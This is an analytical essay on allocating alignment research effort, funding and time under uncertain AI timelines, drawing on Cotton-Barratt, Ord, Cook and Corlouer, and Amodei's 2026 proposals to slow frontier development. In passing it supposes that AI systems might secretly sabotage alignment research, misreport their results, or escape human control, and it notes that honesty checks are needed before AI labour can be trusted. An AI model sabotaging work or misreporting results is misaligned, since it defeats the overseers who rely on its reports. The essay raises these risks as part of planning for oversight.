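Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that extra work is worth more if the deadline is early. When a problem's difficulty is uncertain by several factors of ten, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra researcher-year then raises that chance by an amount inversely proportional to the total work done by the deadline. If people will have done 100 researcher-years of work by an early deadline and 1,000 by a late one, the extra year helps ten times as much if the deadline is early. Returns fall as total work grows, however slowly people do it, so the effect is closer to depletion than to crowding.

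To see whether this outweighs the lower probability of an early deadline, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to compare human-level AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with it arriving "later" (in the 50 years after that). Their median estimates were that it was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant if it came soon, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at later AI.

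A second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today would still be a 1% increase decades later. In this model, work aimed at later AI was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The individual estimates also varied a lot. Estimates of the amount of work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much.

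The low probability given to early AI is an estimate from 2015. If the two periods had seemed equally likely, work aimed at early AI would have come out ahead in both models, by factors of 15 and 3. The other ratios have probably changed as well, since far more people now work on alignment.

Toby Ord had suggested that people should first focus on choosing a direction and expanding the field, and leave most of the research until they could see the problem more clearly. Cotton-Barratt qualified this by arguing that many people will be able to prepare for a late deadline, but only those working now can prepare for an early one.

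In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord warned against planning around any single date. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. His example of a slow project is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the project keeps 80% of its value. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. On his forecast, the same book would keep less than half of its value.

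By the same reasoning, a five-year chain of theory has an 80% chance of being ready in time on Ord's forecast, and a ten-year chain slightly more than 50%. Ord guesses that if somebody's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the risk that AI comes first. He thinks governments and academics should prepare more for early AI, but that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects such as founding a research field or completing a PhD. He also accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work now and, he thinks, sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late.

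### Which work should people leave to AI?

People who expect AI research labour to arrive have a reason to start the longest chains first. Suppose 20 researchers face two pieces of work: a chain of theory that takes five years and occupies four people, and 200 researcher-years of testing that divides perfectly. In four years they will gain AI labour equal to 1,000 testers, and the deadline is a year later.

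If four people start on the theory now, the other 16 complete 64 researcher-years of testing before the AI labour arrives. The AI systems do the remaining 136 in less than two months, and the theory is finished just in time. If all 20 people start with the testing instead, the AI systems finish it six days sooner, but the theory is four years late. AI labour can quickly make up for neglected testing, but it may not make up for lost years of theory.

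The plan works less well if the chain is too long. If the theory takes eight years, four people who start now will be only halfway through when the AI labour arrives, and they could have spent those 16 researcher-years on testing. Their work is useful only if the AI systems can continue it at least four times as fast as people. Without the head start, the systems would have to work eight times as fast.

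An early start also gains little if AI speeds up thinking enough. AI systems that thought ten times as fast as people could complete the five-year theory from scratch in six months. Starting now would then be insurance in case AI systems turn out to be much better at running tests than at finding new concepts.

The strongest reason to do some of the divisible work first is that people may need it before they can trust AI labour. Suppose 80 of the 200 researcher-years of testing are spent checking whether the AI systems report their results honestly. All 20 people could finish these checks just as the AI labour arrived. If four of them worked on theory, the other 16 would finish the checks a year later, at the deadline. The theory would be ready, but until then it would have been unsafe to use the AI systems for the remaining 120 researcher-years of testing. Hiring four more people now would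 solve this, because 20 could do the checks while four worked on theory.

Carlsmith puts this preparation at the centre of his plan for short timelines. He borrows the alignment researcher Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that it would help people build one. He therefore thinks researchers should not judge their chances by asking whether people could solve the whole problem without AI help.

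Carlsmith lists several ways the plan could fail even if the AI systems were capable enough. The systems might secretly sabotage the research, or developers might not put enough effort into adapting them for alignment work. Too little time or computing power might remain once the systems were ready. He considers these practical failures extremely serious and says he has no fancy response to them.

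Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work to train AI systems on and few experts to judge what they produce. This makes early theoretical work more useful than the simple example suggests. Even theorists who never finish their chain can leave behind worked examples and criticisms that developers could use to train an AI researcher, and the theorists could help judge its output. So the work to start first is whatever has the least slack, whether that is a long chain of theory or the tests that AI labour has to wait for. People can leave testing to the AI systems if it is neither urgent nor a prerequisite for using them.

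### How fast should funders spend?

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how quickly a single funder should spend money on preparing for human-level AI. Each year the funder could save money or spend it on research or on influence over AI development. If safety was hard, the best plan was to spend about 35% of the money each year during the 2020s if the median arrival date was 2030, but well under 10% if it was 2050. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%.

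A fund that spends 35% of its remaining money every year, with no investment returns, has 12% left after five years, while one that spends 5% a year has 77%. Even with short timelines, it can make sense to keep some money back for a final push. In the model, if funders recognised that AI was about to arrive and spent 10% of their money in the last six months, the plan did 36% better than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it did 56% better. That money might pay for AI labour as well as people, if AI labour were available by then.

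Cook and Corlouer also found that funders should spend faster if research was either highly serial or highly parallel than if it was in between. They had not yet explained the result for serial research. In their model, serial research becomes more expensive as results accumulate, because only a few people can solve the remaining problems. The model does not make serial research take a fixed number of years, so the result does not test whether to start long chains early. The percentages also depend on Cook and Corlouer's guesses about factors such as diminishing returns and funding growth.

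### Buying people or buying time

An AI company or a government could also slow down AI development, which would give every alignment researcher more time. In the crowding model with an exponent of 0.5, 10% more time brings 10% more progress, while 10% more people bring only about 5% more. The table shows how large the staff would have to be to make up for not having an extra year.

| λ | With two years left | With eight years left |
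|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.7 times as large | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.25 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.2 | 7.6 times | 1.8 times |

With two years left and an exponent of 0.5, a team of 100 would need 125 more people to match the progress it could make with an extra year. The extra year would help even more for the new theorists who need 18 months to get started. It would triple their productive time from six months to 18, and matching that without the extra year would take nine times as many of them.

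In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more time before models reach critical levels of capability. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" and they used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Amodei, 2026). NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists his four priorities for that time: alignment research, understanding what happens inside models, better testing, and more reliable operations, including monitoring systems and the isolated environments where agents run.

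More than three years earlier, an open letter had asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Amodei did not sign it. He still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers now have an almost endless amount to learn from today's models.

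This is a good argument about experiments but a weaker one about theory. If alignment depends mainly on long chains of thought, as Nate Soares believes, an extra year would have been just as useful in 2023.

Time may become even more valuable once AI labour is available. If trustworthy AI systems increased the number of alignment researchers from 100 to 10,000, then at an exponent of 0.5 each further year would bring as much progress as ten years did before. But the same systems could also speed up capability research, so alignment would benefit most if developers held back only the capability work.

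Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The restriction as he describes it would not stop them from using the model for alignment research. Amodei wants the waiting period to become law, with a government agency able to extend it.

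Anthropic has started with smaller steps. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period. It also moved more than 100 employees from capability teams to alignment and security.

How much time such measures gain depends on whether they affect the critical path. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated this with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period would postpone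 these by about two and four weeks, respectively. But the six-week delay to one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues meanwhile. These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low.

On these estimates, moving staff may have been the more valuable step. Suppose 1,000 people across the field were working on alignment, two years remained, and the exponent was 0.5. If the 100 extra people all worked on alignment, they would raise progress by about 5%, as much as five more weeks would. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of them went to security and all of them would need time to learn the work. But taking them off capability research also slows that research, so one transfer can both add people to alignment and give them more time.

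A charitable funder can hire researchers but cannot order an AI company to wait, so she can only buy time indirectly, for example by supporting independent evaluators who check whether companies keep to an agreed pace. At an exponent of 0.5 and with two years left, a grant that gave 1,000 researchers one more month would be worth as much as hiring about 85 more. If the grant had only a 10% chance of success, it would be worth about as much as hiring eight.

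### Objections to slowing down

Competition is the most obvious difficulty. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of what they knew about the risks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that scientific rivals may manage to hold back, but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

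If one company slows down and its rivals don't, it can gain no more time than its lead. A company three months ahead can wait three months before somebody else builds the same thing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September proposal, but governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

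Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to speed up medical research enormously. He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly for this reason and partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Other critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so a slowdown probably has to be international. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, and the government would look for ways to slow China down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second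 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the remaining work. An extra year or two could be enough if most of it is experiments that many people and AI systems can run at once. If it is several long steps that must be done in order, Lifland's estimate of many years is more plausible, and hiring more people would not shorten the work much.

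Amodei has also suggested tying the pace to checkpoints instead of a fixed length of time. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before deploying it or improving it further. The wait would last as long as the work took. But researchers would have to agree on what evidence was sufficient, and Lifland thinks limits on the computing power companies use for AI research are more promising for now.

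### Four situations

The best allocation depends on how near the deadline is and on whether AI labour becomes useful before then, which requires that people can rely on its results. Carlsmith expects some AI systems to be capable of excellent alignment research before AI systems can escape human control. If he is right and useful AI labour still comes too late, the main reason will be that developers failed to make it trustworthy, and people can already work on that problem.

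Nobody can be sure which situation in the table they are in, so a funder should not spend all her money preparing for one. She could weight each situation by how likely it is and how much her money would change the outcome. An experienced theorist and a new engineer could also reasonably prepare for different situations.

| Situation | People | Money | AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near deadline, AI labour arrives first | Most work on the tests and supervision that AI labour needs. A few start chains that they could finish in time or that AI systems could continue. | Spend quickly, but keep a reserve for computing power. Try to buy time for the period just after AI labour arrives. | Start with divisible work that people can check, then use it to test ideas from theory. |
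| Near deadline, AI labour arrives too late | Experienced researchers work on problems that already have a roadmap, using approaches that rest on different assumptions. Hire newcomers only for work they can learn in weeks. | Spend almost everything. An extra year is worth more than doubling the staff if λ is 0.5 or less. | Use existing agents for tasks with a clear score, and don't plan around anything better. |
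| Distant deadline, AI labour arrives first | Start the longest chains now. Finish the tests that AI labour needs before it arrives, and leave other divisible work until then. | Spend steadily on theory and training, and save more for computing power. | Run many copies on divisible work and the fastest copies on whatever is left of the long chains. |
| Distant deadline, AI labour arrives too late | Start the longest chains now, train newcomers and future supervisors, and spread divisible work over many years to limit crowding. | Spend more slowly, and invest early in expanding the field. | Treat it as a tool that saves researchers some time, not as a replacement for them. |
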